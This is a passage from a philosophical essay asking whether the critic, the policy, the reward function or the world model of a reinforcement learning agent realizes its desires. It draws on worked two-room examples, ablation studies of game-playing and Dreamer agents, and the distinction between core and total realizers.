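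Ruth Millikan and David Papineau defend a version of the action theory in which desires are states with the function of producing actions, rather than dispositions to act. Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player makes this version attractive. The player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to double-fault without wanting to. The function version correctly implies that his belief is not a desire to double-fault, because causing double faults is not its function.

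The parts of a trained agent can have functions of this kind. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares learning with natural selection, since both preserve things because of their effects. Training preserved the agent's preference for left because going left led to the reward in room B. So the preference's function is to get the agent to that reward, even after the builder swaps the corridors. If Radioman's quirk came from a random brain injury, it has no function.

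This distinguishes the policy from Radioman, but it makes the agent's desires depend on its past. Butlin accepts a similar consequence for agency. Developers could train a second network to copy a reinforcement learning agent, using the agent's recorded outputs as the correct answers. The copy might behave exactly like the original, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its training did not depend on the consequences of its actions. A system that learned in the right way and has since stopped learning is still an agent, on his view. By Butlin's standard, Dreamer 4 would become an agent only in the last phase of training, since its policy begins by imitating recorded players.

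If desires depend on history in the same way, two networks could be in identical states while only one had a desire. Then the policy's state would not suffice for the desire, even together with the rest of the agent. An action theorist would have to include the agent's history in the total realizer or treat it as a background condition.

### Creatures that cannot act

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers raise the opposite problem, since they seem to have desires without any disposition to act. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the weather, whose bodies are incapable of any behaviour. Tan describes them as full of hope on sunny days and despairing on cloudy ones, so it seems natural to say that they want the sun to shine.

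An engineer could build a rough counterpart to the Weather Watchers by leaving out the policy. The machine would watch the sky through a camera, receive a reward of 1 for each sunny hour, and learn to assign a higher value to a clear dawn than to a dark cloud. It is a less persuasive example than the Weather Watchers because it has no feelings. But if either wants sunshine, desire doesn't require a policy, and the action theory is wrong about what desire is. The policy might still help to realize desires in agents that have one, but it would be hard to call it the most distinctive part of what realizes them.

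Some action theorists reply that attitudes towards things we cannot affect are only wishes. *Whimsical Desires* (2007) argues that some of them are genuine desires. Wanting what no action could achieve often seems whimsical, but concern for other people can make such a desire serious. For his mother's sake, a man might want his father to have lived another year, and it would be strange to tell him that he doesn't really want it.

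Another reply is that the Weather Watchers *would* make the sun shine if they could. After all, action theorists already say that people keep their dispositions to act while asleep or drugged. Tan answers that nobody can be disposed to do what they are unable to do, since otherwise people would be disposed to photosynthesize and walk through walls. But nothing about a person's present state of mind determines whether she would photosynthesize if she had the right cells, whereas a Weather Watcher's attitude to the sun seems to determine which way it would push a lever that controlled the clouds.

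However, this reply does not support the case for the policy. If the engineer later gave the camera machine a lever and an untrained policy, the machine's rewards and its critic's estimates would determine which way it learned to push. An action theorist who counts this as a disposition to act has to accept that an agent can have such a disposition without a policy, and that the critic and the reward function are the best candidates for its core realizer in that case.

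### The case of heroin

Some people who compare the brain to an actor-critic agent think human preferences are largely a critic's estimates. One objection is that heroin would greatly excite the reward system of someone who has no wish to take it. On this argument, her brain's counterpart of the policy stores the fact that she doesn't want heroin, as a result of the life she has led. Her reward circuitry alone would therefore lack some of the information about what she values.

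Defenders of the critic reply that it trained the policy, so it still controls behavior except where the policy generalizes wrongly. They add that the critic directly influences action when people think before they act. Someone who imagines taking heroin may go on to imagine withdrawal and a ruined life, and the very low value the critic assigns to those outcomes counts against the plan.

The appeal to training doesn't favour the critic in particular, since the reward function trained the critic. But the heroin example is a better objection to identifying desires with received reward than to identifying them with the critic's estimates. The critic makes its estimates beforehand, and if it has never encountered heroin, it need not have a high estimate for it, however the reward system would respond on receipt.

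A critic and a policy can still disagree after the agent has tried something. Suppose the agent goes left 99 times out of 100, and its critic's estimates are 1 for room B, 0 for room E and 0.9 for the fork. Without the agent having any way to know it, the reward for leaving room E has risen to 10. One day the agent goes right. The prediction error on entering E is

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0.9 = -0.9$$

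so, with the policy's step size of 1, the probability of going left rises to about 99.8 per cent. The agent then leaves E and receives the reward of 10. With the critic's step size of 0.5, the estimate for E rises to 5. The critic now values E five times as highly as B, while the agent avoids E more than ever. Only when it next happens to go right, perhaps hundreds of trips later, does the new estimate affect the policy. The probability of going left then drops to about 31 per cent.

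On Pober's revised theory, the agent wants to leave room E during those hundreds of trips because it predicts a large reward there. On the action theory, it does not. Pober's answer is somewhat plausible, since a person who enjoyed a new restaurant might keep going to the old one out of habit. But that person would consider the new restaurant if he stopped to think. The agent can't stop to think, and its high estimate for E doesn't affect which way it turns at the fork.

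The defenders' point about imagined outcomes doesn't apply to this agent, because it has no world model. An agent that could look one step ahead would compare $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ for going right with $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ for going left, and would go right on the next trip.

### Looking ahead and acting for reasons

R-Max, a 2002 algorithm that Butlin discusses, is a simple example of an agent that looks ahead. It has one table of the expected next state for each action in each state, and another of the expected reward in each state. To choose an action, R-Max calculates the total reward of every possible sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps and takes the first action of the best sequence.

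An agent can also act for the sake of later rewards without looking ahead. Methods such as Q-learning pass credit for a reward back to the earlier actions that made it possible. Butlin therefore thinks a system doesn't need a world model to be an agent in a minimal sense. Acting for reasons is more demanding, and Butlin attributes it to agents that search forward.

The fork shows why looking ahead might make this difference. We can explain R-Max's choice of left by saying that left leads to room B and that there is a reward there. Both facts correspond to entries in its tables, and the algorithm used those entries to choose. The same facts explain how the one-step agent's policy came to favour left, but the agent does not use them when it turns. In this respect, R-Max is more like Nora, who goes to the kitchen because the tea is there.

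Suppose a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to give an agent reasons to act. Then only agents that look ahead have desires, and the world model looks much more important. Whether it could be the core depends partly on whether we count reward predictions as part of it. R-Max's model contains a table of rewards, and so does MuZero's, in effect. If we count these, some part of the world model may well be the core, but only because the world model contains a learned reward model.

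Without the rewards, the model looks more like a set of beliefs. R-Max's other table records which room each corridor leads to, and the algorithm corrects the table if a prediction is false. The same table would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to avoid room B. Butlin similarly argues that being good at predicting how its user will respond would not make a chatbot an agent. To write things for their effects, it would also have to evaluate the possible future states of the conversation and use those evaluations to choose its words.

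A desire also has to be *for* something, and the model helps determine what that is, in addition to supplying beliefs. If an agent's model contains nothing that represents diamonds, its critic could still respond strongly to blue pixels, but it would be hard to call this a desire for diamonds.

We can therefore divide the model into two parts. Its representation of the exit of room B gives the desire its content, so that representation belongs to the desire's total realizer. Its information about the corridors realizes a belief. If the builder swaps the corridors and the table changes to match, the agent still wants to leave room B but takes a different route. The corridor information belongs to the desire's total realizer only if a total realizer includes the agent's entire mental state, as it does on Pober's reading of Shoemaker. The corridor information is not the core on either reading.

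The model also changes what the action theory implies. An agent that looks ahead can satisfy the careful version of the theory, because it is disposed to do whatever its model predicts will get it to the exit. Its predicted rewards determine which outcome it pursues, along with its critic where the search can't reach the reward. The disposition depends less on a policy, since R-Max has no separately stored policy and AlphaZero's policy mostly directs its search. The careful version, which deals better with Radioman, therefore places the core in the parts that evaluate outcomes. The search procedure and any policy that guides it are non-core, since they work the same way whatever the agent wants.

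### Desire as a pattern in the whole agent

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for desires in any part of the agent. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, argues that to have an attitude is mainly to have a set of dispositions that matches a stereotype well enough. The stereotype is the cluster of features that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of the attitude, including dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. If Nora wants tea, she is apt to put the kettle on, to be disappointed if the tin is empty, and to notice when someone else has a cup.

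Schwitzgebel's account handles the two counterexamples better than the simple action theory does. Radioman matches very little of the stereotype for wanting a radio on, while the Weather Watchers, who have the feelings and thoughts that go with wanting sunshine, match much of the stereotype for that desire.

Schwitzgebel compares attitudes to personality traits. To be extraverted is to enjoy parties, talk a lot, like meeting new people and so on, and we wouldn't expect to find one part of Ben that is his extraversion. He contrasts this view with the idea that a person desires something by having a representation of it in a metaphorical "Desire Box". He calls an account of a mental state deep if it identifies the state with something that underlies the surface pattern, such as a brain state or a piece of functional architecture, and superficial if it identifies the state with the pattern itself.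 In this sense, it is a deep account to say that a desire is a state of either the critic or the policy.

He tests deep accounts with two imaginary cases. In one, a brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's "Belief Box" which means that giraffes are born six feet tall. But Andi would guess three feet if asked, and would be surprised if a zookeeper told her they were born six feet tall. In the other, aliens from Beta Hydri happily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleasure when they succeed, and think well of others who make the same trade. We would naturally say that they value molybdenum over gold, though we know nothing about their insides.

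The agent that has visited room E once resembles Andi. Its critic contains a high number for E, but the agent has almost none of the dispositions that go with wanting to be there, so Schwitzgebel's account supports the action theorist's answer. The aliens are less of a problem for the view that the critic realizes desire, because a functionalist can say that a critic realizes it in some agents and something else does on Beta Hydri.

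On Schwitzgebel's account, no part of an agent is the core realizer of its desires. The policy is largely responsible for the agent's dispositions to act. The critic helps to produce its prediction errors, which are the nearest thing it has to disappointment, and a world model would account for what it expects. All three contribute to the pattern of dispositions that makes up a desire, as does the encoding they work from, while the power supply is a background condition. Schwitzgebel also lets us emphasize different parts of this pattern depending on our interests. Someone who cares mostly about behaviour might say that Dreamer 4 wants diamonds, while someone who cares about feelings might deny it, even if they agree about everything the agent is disposed to do.

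The main drawback of this view concerns how desires explain actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Morillo argues that desires must be distinct from actions because they explain actions nontrivially. If wanting tea is partly a disposition to make it, then saying that Nora made tea because she wanted some tells us that the action was typical of her, but not what inside her produced it. Functionalists who take desires to be internal causes want to know that cause as well. Schwitzgebel need not deny that there is one. He leaves internal causes aside only for his present purposes, and an engineer who accepts his account can still investigate how the parts produce the pattern, without calling any of them the desire.

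## What happens when parts are removed or swapped

An engineer can test what a part of an agent contributes by removing it and seeing what changes. Neuroscientists do something similar when they study brain damage or stimulate a small region. Wilson and Craver call these "bottom up" experiments, because the scientist alters a component and watches the behaviour of the whole. The method works better on agents than on brains, because an engineer can copy an agent exactly, change a single number in the copy and compare the two.

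The two-room agent is simple enough to work through by hand. After its first trip to the left, its critic's estimates are 0.56 for the fork, 0.9 for room B and 0.1 for room E, and its policy assigns a probability of 0.579 to going left.

### Deleting the critic or the policy

First, suppose an engineer deletes the critic and every other signal the agent could learn from. The probability of going left stays at 0.579, because it depends only on two numbers in the policy. The agent can no longer learn, so this probability won't change whatever happens next, even if leaving room B begins to bring a reward of −100.

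The agent needs some learning signal to adapt, but that signal need not come from a critic, so the engineer has to delete the other signals as well. Without a critic, the agent could wait until the end of each episode and adjust its preferences by the whole return. A trip to the left, with a return of 0.9, would then raise the probability of going left from 0.579 to about 0.746.

On the simple action theory, the agent that can no longer learn still wants to leave room B, because it is as disposed to go left as before. Its stored preferences are its standing desire and the policy's activity at the fork is its occurrent desire, and the deletion affects neither. On both reward theories, the agent has lost the standing desire, because nothing in it treats leaving room B as a reward or predicts that it will be one. It now goes left out of habit, as a retired postman might walk his old round every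 morning without wanting to deliver anything.

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, distinguishes learning from liking and wanting. He guesses that even without learning, rewards might trigger liking and inclinations to act might trigger wanting. This would favour the action theorist. He also describes a practical counterpart of the deletion, in which developers train video game characters beforehand so that they only execute learned rules during play.

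The engineer could instead replace the policy with a blank one that goes left or right with equal probability. This removes the inclination to go left, but the critic's estimates are enough to restore it soon. The probability of going left rises from 0.5 to about 0.562 if the agent's next trip is to the left (a prediction error of 0.25), and to about 0.615 if it is to the right (an error of −0.47). Someone who thinks that the critic realizes the standing desire could therefore say that the agent wanted to leave room B throughout and had only forgotten which way to turn.

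### Pairing the critic with another policy

In the second case, the engineer keeps the original critic but connects it to a policy that goes right with probability 0.9. The critic still rates room B far above room E. The agent will probably go right anyway, and the error is then

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.56 = -0.47$$

This lowers the probability of going right only to about 0.891. The correction is small because the algorithm multiplies the error by only $1 - 0.9$.

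A second trip to the right has even less effect, lowering the probability to about 0.885. By then the critic has begun to adapt to the new policy. Its estimate for the fork fell to 0.325 after the first trip, because an agent that mostly goes right can expect little reward from there. If the agent goes left on its second trip instead, the error is 0.485 and the probability of going right falls much further, to about 0.775. Behaviour therefore follows the policy at first but, if learning continues, shifts over many trips towards the option to which the critic assigns a higher value.

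The critic and the policy conflict here, as they did in the agent that kept avoiding room E after finding a large reward there, and the two sides would disagree in the same way. A defender of the critic has to say that this agent acts against its desire nine times out of ten. The only sign of such a desire is the negative error after each trip to the right.

The case is a problem for anyone who locates the *occurrent* desire in the critic, because the critic's estimates are used only after the agent has turned. If an occurrent desire is what moves the agent to act, it has to be in the policy. The critic could still realize a standing desire, but it would be a strange one, because it would never become active in time to influence a turn. Ben's desire for skates, though usually inactive, can send him to the shop.

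### Moving the reward

In the third case, the agent has its original critic and policy again, but it now gets the reward of 1 for leaving room E and nothing for leaving room B. Suppose the agent happens to go left on its next two trips.

| | Critic's estimate for room B | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward moves | 0.9 | 0.579 |
| After one trip to the left | 0.45 | 0.630 |
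| After two trips to the left | 0.225 | 0.580 |

The first trip makes the agent *more* likely to go left. As it enters room B, the critic still has its old estimate of 0.9, so the error is 0.25 and the policy's preference for left increases. The estimate falls to 0.45 only when the agent leaves the room without a reward. On the second trip, the lower estimate gives an error of −0.28 at the fork, which cancels the earlier increase.

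After two trips, the critic's estimate for room B has fallen by three quarters, while the policy has barely changed. In the second case, the critic was the same and the policy was different. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If one patient can no longer recognize faces but can still read, and another can recognize faces but not read, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. Similarly, the agent's estimate of a room and its inclination to go there are separate states, and either can change without the other. We cannot determine from the experiments which of the two to call the desire.

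If the agent keeps visiting both rooms, the critic's estimates will approach 0 for room B and 1 for room E. The critic will then follow the reward function, but this doesn't show that the reward function is the real desire. Nora's belief about whether there is milk in the fridge also follows what is in the fridge, yet the milk is not part of her belief. Original reward theorists have a better reason for choosing the reward function, because their definition of desire supports that choice. As when the agent was in Homer's position, they would say that the agent's standing desire changed at once, while Pober would say that it changes with the predictions.

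Deleting the reward function is a poor test, because the algorithm treats a missing reward as a reward of 0. The critic's estimate for room B would then fall exactly as it does when the reward moves.

Engineers sometimes make the critic resemble the source of reward from the start. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes training a language model to write summaries that people like, with a critic that begins as a copy of the reward model. But if someone replaced the reward model halfway through training, the critic would keep predicting the old scores until it learned the new ones.

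### Causing a desire and realizing it

The reward function shapes the critic, and the critic shapes the policy. If the engineer wiped the policy, the critic could rebuild it, and if she wiped both, the reward function could rebuild both. This does not show that the desire is in the reward function, because the engineer who wrote the reward function could also write it again, and nobody thinks that she is part of the agent's desire.

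The original cause of a desire is often not part of what realizes it. Nora's grandmother may have taught her to like tea, and might be able to teach her again if she lost the taste, but Nora would still want tea after her grandmother died. By contrast, what realizes a desire has to be in place while the person has it. Similarly, a neuron without working sodium channels does not produce a normal action potential, even if the channels worked yesterday.

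Deleting the critic leaves the agent's inclination to go left intact, so by this test the critic helped to cause the inclination but does not realize it. Deleting the policy leaves the prediction that room B will be rewarding, but deleting the critic removes it, so the critic realizes the prediction. An action theorist and a defender of Pober's theory can accept both results, because they disagree about whether the inclination or the prediction is the desire.

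Wilson and Craver do not require a realizer to exist at the same time as what it realizes. The *Mona Lisa* would not be the *Mona Lisa* if someone other than Leonardo had painted it, and a perfect forgery of a dollar bill is not a dollar bill. They therefore allow for historical realizers, which include facts about a thing's past. If desires also depended on their history in this way, a critic that no longer exists could still be part of the total realizer of a desire the agent has now.

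However, they also see that this makes it harder to explain what a state does, because many different histories could lead to the same causal powers. An engineer could type the preferences 0.16 and −0.16 into a new policy by hand, and it would go left exactly as often as the trained one. A functionalist who takes desires to be internal causes therefore has good reason to leave the deleted critic out of the realizer, while someone who defines desires by the functions they acquired in training has less reason to.

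### Game-playing programs without search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, with and without its critic helping to choose moves. In its normal form, the program searched ahead for five seconds before each move and used its critic to evaluate the positions it reached. In the reduced form, it played the move its policy rated most probable, without searching.

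On the Elo scale of playing strength, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has a 75 per cent chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The full program was stronger than every earlier version, but without search it was slightly weaker than the program that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) reports a similar comparison for a much smaller chess program, trained for two and a half days. At each level of search, the program played 100 games against each of two versions of Stockfish 13, a conventional chess program that Braun limited to a fixed amount of calculation. The results against the more evenly matched version were as follows.

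| Simulated continuations per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The weights are the same in every row. The first hundred simulations add about 800 points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds fewer than 140. (Ratings from the Go and chess experiments are not comparable with each other.)

These losses don't show that the critic is central to what the program wants, because an agent can play worse without losing its desire to win. A tired chess player who can no longer calculate variations still wants to win. Braun's network plays weaker moves without search, but they still look like attempts at the same thing.

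These experiments also do not isolate the critic's contribution, because removing search takes away the critic's evaluations, the simulated moves and the extra computation together. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that networks of this kind learn from games played with search. When they play without it, their weaker moves lead to a different distribution of positions from the one they trained on, which may explain some of the drop in performance.

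A better test of desire would change which positions the critic rates highly and leave the search running. Reversing the sign of every estimate, so that lost positions counted as won, would make the program steer towards losing positions wherever its search could not reach the end of the game. With the search off, the same change would not affect its play, at least until it learned from new games. Both predictions follow from how the algorithm works. So in these programs the critic can realize part of an occurrent desire only when the search is on.

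The policy can also perform very well on its own. The chess program Leela follows the AlphaZero design, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that its policy plays strongly without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later Leela network as playing at grandmaster level with only its policy, and reports that it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Those wins alone don't establish grandmaster strength, because players normally need a rating of 2500 to become grandmasters. Leela's policy learned from searches guided by a critic, and it retains much of what those searches found after the critic stops running.

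### Removing learning signals from Dreamer

Researchers often study a component by training a new agent without it and comparing the scores, a method known as ablation. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) did this with the second version of Dreamer. Dreamer's world model learned to encode the screen using two main signals, from reconstructing the image and from predicting the reward. The experimenters stopped one signal at a time from shaping the encoding and trained the agent on 55 games.

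Without the image signal, performance fell on 51 games, improved on three and was tied on one. Without the reward signal, it fell on 22, improved on 15 and was tied on 18. Hafner and colleagues later made a similar comparison with the third version on 14 tasks, blocking the critic's signal along with the reward signal, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

These results do not show that images matter more to the agent's desires than rewards do. In both experiments, the agent still learned to predict rewards and still trained its policy to obtain them. The only change was that rewards did not influence how it encoded the scene. An agent that encodes the scene too poorly to tell a ladder from a wall will do badly whatever it wants. Each agent also trained entirely under the altered conditions, so the scores are evidence about how an ability is acquired, not about which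 parts of a finished agent sustain it.

Even the learning signal from image reconstruction can be replaced. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) presents a variant whose world model learns by predicting its own internal representations instead of reconstructing its input images. A large drop in performance when a component is removed therefore shows only that the agent needed something to serve that component's function.

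A recent Dreamer-type agent comes closer to a real swap. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes an agent with one world model and two pairs of critic and policy. One pair learns exploration from a reward based on the agent's own learning, and the other learns a task from that task's reward. In one training regime, the task reward does not influence the world model or the exploration policy. The agent then behaves differently depending on which pair is in control, even though both use the same world model.

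Suppose an agent uses one critic and policy to explore and another critic and policy to perform the task, with the same world model for both. If the agent has a different desire in each phase, the world model doesn't distinguish the two desires, so by Block's criterion it can't be the core realizer. But the critic and policy are swapped together, so we can't tell from the swap which of them makes the difference.

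Dreamer 4 allows a finer separation. During reinforcement learning, Hafner and colleagues freeze the large network that contains the world model and adjust only the policy and the critic. They also keep a frozen copy of the policy that learned by imitation. Putting this copy into the finished agent would therefore make it play as it did before reinforcement learning, even with the trained critic still in place. Since the critic does not run when the agent plays, everything that reinforcement learning added to the agent's behaviour is in the policy. They mention that adjusting the large network as well brings small further benefits. In that version, the changes behind the new behaviour would be spread across the policy and the large network.

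### Language models without a critic

Developers of language models normally delete the critic after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) observed that most researchers and engineers who train with PPO deploy only the policy and usually do not save or release the critic. Some developers have also stopped using a critic in training. The *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes language models that a Chinese company trained mostly with a variant of PPO that has no critic. The more recent GRPO has no critic either.

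Discarding the critic at the end of training is an example of the first case on a much larger scale. If the model wants to give helpful answers, the discarded critic does not help realize that desire now, unless the desire's history counts as part of its realizer.

*Don't throw away your value model!* proposed keeping the critic and using it to guide a search through possible continuations of a text, much as AlphaZero searches through moves. The critic could then help choose words. Whether it contributes to an occurrent desire depends on what it has learned and how engineers connect it to the rest of the system.

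Discarding the separate critic, however, may not remove every estimate of future reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates inside the policy. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its eventual answer would be correct. The probe did nearly as well when it could read less than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer. They call these "value neurons".

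They then set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero and tested the model on a set of mathematics problems, of which it had originally solved 75.2 per cent. Its score fell to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. When they set the same number of random neurons to zero instead, it scored between 73.4 and 77.0 per cent. The damage was somewhat selective. In one layer, zeroing the value neurons reduced the score on a second set of mathematics problems from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, but the score on one test of factual recall rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent and on another fell only from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent.

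Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Some of the chosen neurons may have unusually large activity, which could make them important for reasons unrelated to reward. For comparison, they also removed neurons selected by a standard measure of importance. This reduced the score to 48.2 per cent in one layer, so a large loss does not require removing neurons that predict reward. The experiment shows that the model needs the chosen neurons to reason well and that a probe can read an estimate of success from them, but it does not yet show that the model uses them *as* an estimate of success.

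Even if it does, the estimate need not be a desire. A student can expect to fail at a problem she badly wants to solve. Xu and colleagues use the value neurons to predict the model's confidence, which is closer to a belief than to a desire. On Pober's theory, the prediction would also have to belong to a reward system to count as a desire, but these neurons no longer drive learning once training ends.

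### What each criterion picks out

The table applies the three criteria for the core to these cases. The column for Pober's criterion is based on his revised reward theory, because uniqueness alone is not enough to choose between the critic and the reward function.

| Case | Wilson: most readily identified as crucial | Block: what distinguishes the desire from an alternative | Pober: what is unique to the desire |
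|---|---|---|---|
| Critic and all other learning signals deleted | The policy, if we ask why the agent goes left | The policy, compared with an agent that tends to go right | No core, because nothing predicts reward |
| Original critic with a policy that goes right | The policy at first; the critic, if we ask where the behaviour is heading | The policy, if this agent and the original want different things | The critic |
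| Reward moved to room E, after two trips to the left | The reward function, because someone has just changed it | The critic or the reward function, compared with the agent before the move | The critic |
| Game-playing program with search | The search or the critic, depending on the question | The critic, compared with a program that aims to lose | The critic |
| The same program without search | The policy | The policy, compared with one that tends to choose losing moves | The critic, although it does not influence the move |
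| One world model with two critic–policy pairs | The pair in control | The pair in control, compared with the other pair | The critic in that pair |
| Language model deployed without its critic | The policy | The policy, compared with the model before reinforcement learning | No core, unless something inside the policy still belongs to a reward system |

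## Whether the distinction settles the disagreement

Suppose two engineers, Ines and Tom, are discussing a chess program that searches ahead before each move. Ines says the critic realizes the program's desire to win. Tom says a critic couldn't want anything by itself, and that the critic, the policy, the search and the model of the game realize the desire together. Ines holds a single-part view, on which one component of an agent realizes its desires, while Tom holds a distributed view, on which several components do so together.

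Ines and Tom may not really disagree. If Tom pressed her, Ines would probably say that the critic needs the rest of the program, and that she only meant the critic is the most distinctive part of what realizes the desire. Tom could accept that, because he only denied that the critic is enough by itself. On this account, Ines named the core realizer and Tom named the total realizer.

Nobody seems to have published an argument of this kind about artificial agents, but we can state one in general form:

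1. When people say that one part of an agent realizes a desire, they mean that it is the desire's core realizer.
2. When people say that several parts realize a desire together, they mean that these parts make up its total realizer.
3. The core that single-part theorists name belongs to the total realizer that distributed theorists describe.
4. So both claims can be true of the same desire, and the two sides do not disagree about what realizes it.

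All three premises are true of Ines and Tom, but each of them is false of some other people.

### People whom the argument does not reconcile

Some people think that the desire *is* the core. On Pober's hybrid functionalism, for example, a critic's state could itself be a desire. Block, by contrast, assumes, at least for the purposes of his paper, that an experience is identical to its *total* neural basis. If Tom thought the same about desire, he would contradict Pober, because a desire can't be identical both to the critic's state and to the state of the whole program when one is only a part of the other. Pober recognizes this, and remarks that a hybrid functionalist has to choose whether the belief is the larger state that plays the common-sense role or the smaller state at its core.

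Role functionalists don't have to choose between the core and total realizers, because they identify the desire with neither and can accept that it has both. The reconciling argument therefore works better for them than for realizer functionalists.

The distinction also doesn't settle the disagreement between two people who both hold a single-part view. If Ines names the critic as the core realizer and a colleague names the policy, they might still agree about everything in the total realizer. They could both be right if they were making different comparisons. But if they are both asking what distinguishes this agent from one that wants to lose, at least one of them is wrong.

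Distributed theorists can disagree about where the total realizer ends. Suppose Tom counts the policy as a non-core part, while his friend, who defines desire by its connection with reward learning, counts it as a background condition, like the air a banana needs to grow. A critic needs experience to learn from, and the policy supplies this by moving the agent around, but recordings of another agent's trips could supply it too. If an engineer removed the policy and trained the critic on recordings, the friend would say the desire had survived, and Tom would say it had not.

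Wilson admits that more than one system could be a candidate for realizing a property, but he expects such cases to be rare because bodily systems are so complex that in practice we can usually tell which one is relevant. An actor-critic agent has at least two good candidates. The encoding and the policy form a system that can act without learning, while the encoding, the critic and the learning rule form one that can learn without acting. Wilson thinks we discover which system is relevant, but engineers already know what both systems do, and it is hard to see what further discovery would show that one of them is *the* system for desire.

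The argument's third premise is false when the two sides have different theories of desire. Suppose Ines accepts Pober's revised reward theory and names the critic as the core for a trained one-step agent, while Tom is an action theorist. Tom will say that the total realizer consists of the policy and the encoding it works from, because the disposition to act no longer depends on the critic. Ines's core isn't part of Tom's total realizer, so they can't be describing the core and the whole of one realizer, and at most one of them is right about the agent's desire. This is a serious limitation, because disagreements about the parts of an agent often come from different theories of desire.

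A dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel would reject the argument because he thinks a desire is a pattern in the whole agent and has no core. One could reply that it must have a core in Wilson's sense, since we will usually identify some part most readily as crucial. The dispositionalist can accept this without changing his view. But Ines wanted to make a claim about how the agent works, and this sense of "core" makes her claim partly about which part she finds most salient. If she adopts a stricter criterion, such as Pober's, her claim is again about the agent, and the dispositionalist has to deny it.

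### Block and patient G.K.

Block applied the distinction to a dispute about consciousness, and his discussion is a good test of how much it can settle. One of his examples is G.K., a patient whose brain injury causes visuo-spatial extinction. People with this condition can identify a single object on either side, but when there are objects on both sides, they identify the one on the right and say they don't see the one on the left.

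Geraint Rees and colleagues studied G.K. in a brain scanner. When he said that he did not see a face on his left, his fusiform face area was almost as active as when he reported seeing it. That area is the candidate for the core neural basis of seeing a face, so Block considers three interpretations:

- G.K. experiences the face but doesn't know it, because he can't attend to it.
- G.K. does not experience the face, because activity in the face area is only part of the core.
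- G.K. does not experience the face, because the face area is the core but something else in the total basis is missing.

On every interpretation, G.K. will say that he sees no face, so we cannot use his report to decide which is correct. We need the distinction between core and total realizers to tell the last two interpretations apart, but it does not help us choose between them or decide whether G.K. experiences the face.

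Block thinks this is an instance of a general problem, which he calls the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. To find the neural basis of experience, researchers start with clear cases, in which people are confident about what they are experiencing. But in those cases people also have cognitive access to their experience, which enables them to report it. The researchers therefore can't tell whether they have found the basis of the experience alone or that basis together with the machinery of access. A case of experience without access would separate the two, but nobody could report having one.

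Block points out that defining "conscious" more carefully would not solve this puzzle. Under any definition, we would still want to know whether what it is like to see a face includes the processes that enable us to report it. Water raises no similar puzzle because we are certain that our access to water is not part of what water is. We can therefore draw conclusions about water too far away for anyone ever to observe.

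The distinction between core and total realizers helps Block state the puzzle, but he thinks it takes evidence to solve it. He argues that people's experience, in a certain sense, contains more than they have access to, and that we can find something in the brain that explains this if we assume that the machinery of access is not part of the basis of experience. He accepts that assumption because it makes the explanation possible.

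The two-room agent's critic values room E far more than room B, but its policy still nearly always sends it to B. We can interpret this in three similar ways. The agent may want to leave room E without that desire affecting its behaviour. It may lack that desire because the critic's estimate is only part of the core. Or the estimate may be the whole core, and the agent may lack the desire because its policy is not connected to the critic in the right way. All three interpretations predict that the agent will usually turn left.

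However, the agent differs from G.K. Even if we knew everything about how G.K.'s brain worked, most people would think that we could still wonder what he experienced. Block notes that such questions could matter to a family deciding whether to remove a feeding tube, since patients in a vegetative state might have experiences to which they have no access. In the agent, we know every number and how the algorithm uses it. Unless the agent feels something, it is hard to say what else there is to find out.

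### Minds that extend beyond the brain

Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether things outside the brain can be part of what realizes a mental state. Andy Clark and others think they can. On this view, a notebook where a forgetful man keeps addresses might be part of what realizes his beliefs about where people live. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, inferring that something is part of a person's thinking from the fact that it interacts with the person in the right way. They joke that on Clark's view a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician.

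It would be a similar mistake to infer that the critic is part of the policy's disposition to act from the fact that the two interact closely in training. But the critic might still be part of what realizes a desire for some other reason.

Both sides of this dispute could use Wilson's vocabulary. Someone who agrees with Clark could call the notebook a non-core part of a wide realizer, and someone who agrees with Adams and Aizawa could call it a background condition. They would still disagree about what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa think that cognition involves nonderived content, meaning roughly that it represents things without anyone having given it a meaning, unlike the words in a notebook. They complain that Clark has done little more than hint at an alternative.

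*What is left of the active externalism debate?* distinguishes the question of what counts as a mental state from the question of which mechanisms realize it. It argues that philosophers in this debate have tended to answer the first question by looking for properties that the mechanisms share. Even detailed knowledge of how an agent's critic and policy work isn't enough to determine whether a desire is a disposition to act or a prediction of reward, though one could easily try to answer that question in the same way.

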